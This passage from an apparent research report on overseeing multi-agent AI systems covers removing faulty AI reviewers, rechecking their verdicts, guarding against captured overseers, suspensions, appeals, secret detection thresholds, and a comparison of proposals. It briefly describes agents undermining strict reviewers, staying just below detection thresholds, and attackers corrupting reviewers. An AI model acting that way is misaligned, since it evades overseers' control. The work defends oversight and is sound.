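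Someone must be able to remove a faulty reviewer. The agents under review should not have this power, because they would use it against the strictest reviewers. An overseer who held it alone could dismiss any reviewer that ruled against the overseer. It is safer for a second overseer to decide, based on a measurable test. For instance, someone could regularly slip cases with known answers into the reviewer's workload and replace the reviewer if its error rate passes a published limit. A replacement should be ready before the reviewer is removed, since otherwise risky actions would either stop or go through unchecked.

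Verdicts that a faulty reviewer has already given are a bigger problem. In 2017 the highest court in Massachusetts dismissed more than 20,000 drug cases because they had relied on Annie Dookhan, a state chemist who had been arrested almost five years earlier and had pleaded guilty to tampering with evidence. Cancelling every verdict at once would have freed some guilty people sooner, but keeping them all would have left innocent people with convictions.

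As with A's entries in the project record, how the overseer should treat a removed AI reviewer's verdicts depends on why it was removed. If the overseer only changed suppliers, the verdicts still stand. If an attacker took over the reviewer, every verdict after the takeover is suspect. If the reviewer misread long documents, only cases with long documents need rechecking. The most urgent cases are those where harm is continuing or can still be prevented, such as a wrongful suspension or an approved payment that hasn't gone out. Completed approvals can follow, starting with the most damaging.

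A random sample of a reviewer's verdicts helps to decide how much more checking is needed. If a careful check of 300 verdicts finds no mistakes, the reviewer's error rate is probably below 1%. Sampling works for random errors but gives little protection against an attacker, who might corrupt only the three most important verdicts.

### Capture of the overseer

The main objection to all these designs is that anyone who can revoke standing can also abuse that power or lose it to someone else. An overseer that both admits and removes agents could replace B with an agent of its own and take over the group's votes. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their market needs some central enforcement, and that powerful people, or the agents collectively, might capture it. Whoever captured it could disable the safeguards or use them against others. They recommend several independent overseers but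 don't say how the overseers should share power.

One way to limit the damage from a captured overseer is to split oversight by function, so that different parties admit, audit and remove agents. Someone who captures the party that removes agents can shrink the group but can't fill it with allies. Someone who captures the party that admits agents can bring in bad ones, but the remover can take them out again. A captured auditor can lie, but has to persuade another party to act.

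Another way is to require several overseers to agree. The table assumes three overseers, each with a 5% chance of being captured and a 10% chance of being unreachable, independently of the others. It also assumes that each takes a random time to reply, averaging ten minutes.

| Who must agree to a removal | Chance that captured overseers can remove an agent | Chance that unreachable overseers block a removal | Average wait if all are reachable |
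|---|---|---|---|
| A single overseer | 5% | 10% | 10 minutes |
| Any one of three | 14% | 0.1% | 3 minutes |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% | 8 minutes |
| All three | 0.01% | 27% | 18 minutes |

Requiring two of three overseers to agree is better in every respect than relying on a single overseer. It is also slightly faster, because nobody has to wait for the slowest reply. The advantage shrinks if the overseers are not really independent, for example if they use the same login provider or answer to the same government.

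Even in eight minutes, an agent that acts twice a second could take nearly 1,000 actions while the overseers confer. It therefore makes sense to let any one overseer suspend an agent for, say, an hour, and to require two for anything longer. A captured overseer could still cause an hour's disruption, so the rules should stop it from renewing a suspension on the same evidence and limit how many agents it can suspend at once. During a mass attack like the one on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 agents, a second overseer would have to lift that limit quickly.

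Appeals should go to someone who took no part in the original decision. As long as the agent stays suspended during the appeal, the delay costs its owner money but doesn't endanger the group. At $2,000 a week in lost work, a five-day appeal costs about $1,400, which the overseer can repay if the appeal succeeds.

The proposals disagree about whether rules should be secret. Tomašev and colleagues would hide the exact conditions that trigger an intervention, because agents would otherwise stay just short of them. Pierucci and colleagues would publish every rule, so that agents know what to expect and outsiders can check the enforcement. Secret rules make it easier for an overseer to abuse power by inventing a rule after the fact.

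As a compromise, the overseer can publish the rules and penalties but keep the detection thresholds secret. It deposits a cryptographic fingerprint of the thresholds with an outsider in advance. If A appeals, the overseer reveals the thresholds to the person hearing the appeal, who can use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody changed them.

None of this helps if all the overseers want the same improper thing, such as keeping a competitor out. The best remaining protection may be the members' freedom to leave with a copy of the project record.

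### The proposals side by side

In the table, "specified" means a proposal names a mechanism that would meet the requirement, and "partly" means it covers only some of the requirement or states the goal without a mechanism. The marks apply only to the designs on paper, so a proposal can be marked "specified" even if nobody has built the mechanism or shown that it works.

The table leaves out Reid and colleagues' framework, because it helps organisations choose controls and isn't a single design, and AI reviewers, because they could form part of any of the four proposals. Verified completion is the weakest area, since three of the four have no way to establish it and the fourth includes it only as a goal. None of the four fully specifies exact scope or intact shared state either. The formal models of Liu and colleagues and of Zhu and Wang are much more precise about scope and completion, and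 an overseer could combine them with any of the four designs.

| Requirement | Chan and colleagues | Tomašev and colleagues | Pierucci and colleagues | *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside grant | Partly: links agents to responsible people, but has no rule on who admits them | Specified: registration with a verified owner before entry | Absent: agents begin as active members | Partly: narrow, traceable credentials, but each business sets its own policy |
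| Trusted audit | Partly: IDs and incident reports, but no protection against missing records | Specified: tamper-evident ledger and several independent overseers | Partly: full log of sanctions, but the system that punishes also keeps the log | Partly: tamper-evident logs, but no independent auditor |
| Revocation without consent | Partly: ways to block agents, but no rule on when to revoke certificates | Specified: automatic loss of credentials and frozen deposits | Specified: the Controller suspends the agent | Specified: stop controls that the agent can't reach |
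| Exact scope | Partly: can target one agent, but not one delegation | Partly: graded responses, but no rule for agents with several delegators | Partly: can target one agent, but not one delegation | Partly: graded responses, but no rule for agents with several delegators |
| Verified completion | Absent: no test that old authority has ended | Partly: calls for tracking delegated work, without a method | Absent: no test that old authority has ended | Absent: leaves the ending of credentials and sub-agents to future work |
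| Intact shared state | Partly: reverses actions, but not work built on them | Partly: safe resumption and fees for redundant entries, but no repair of false ones | Absent: no method for repairing records | Partly: restores saved memory, but doesn't trace what a bad entry affected |
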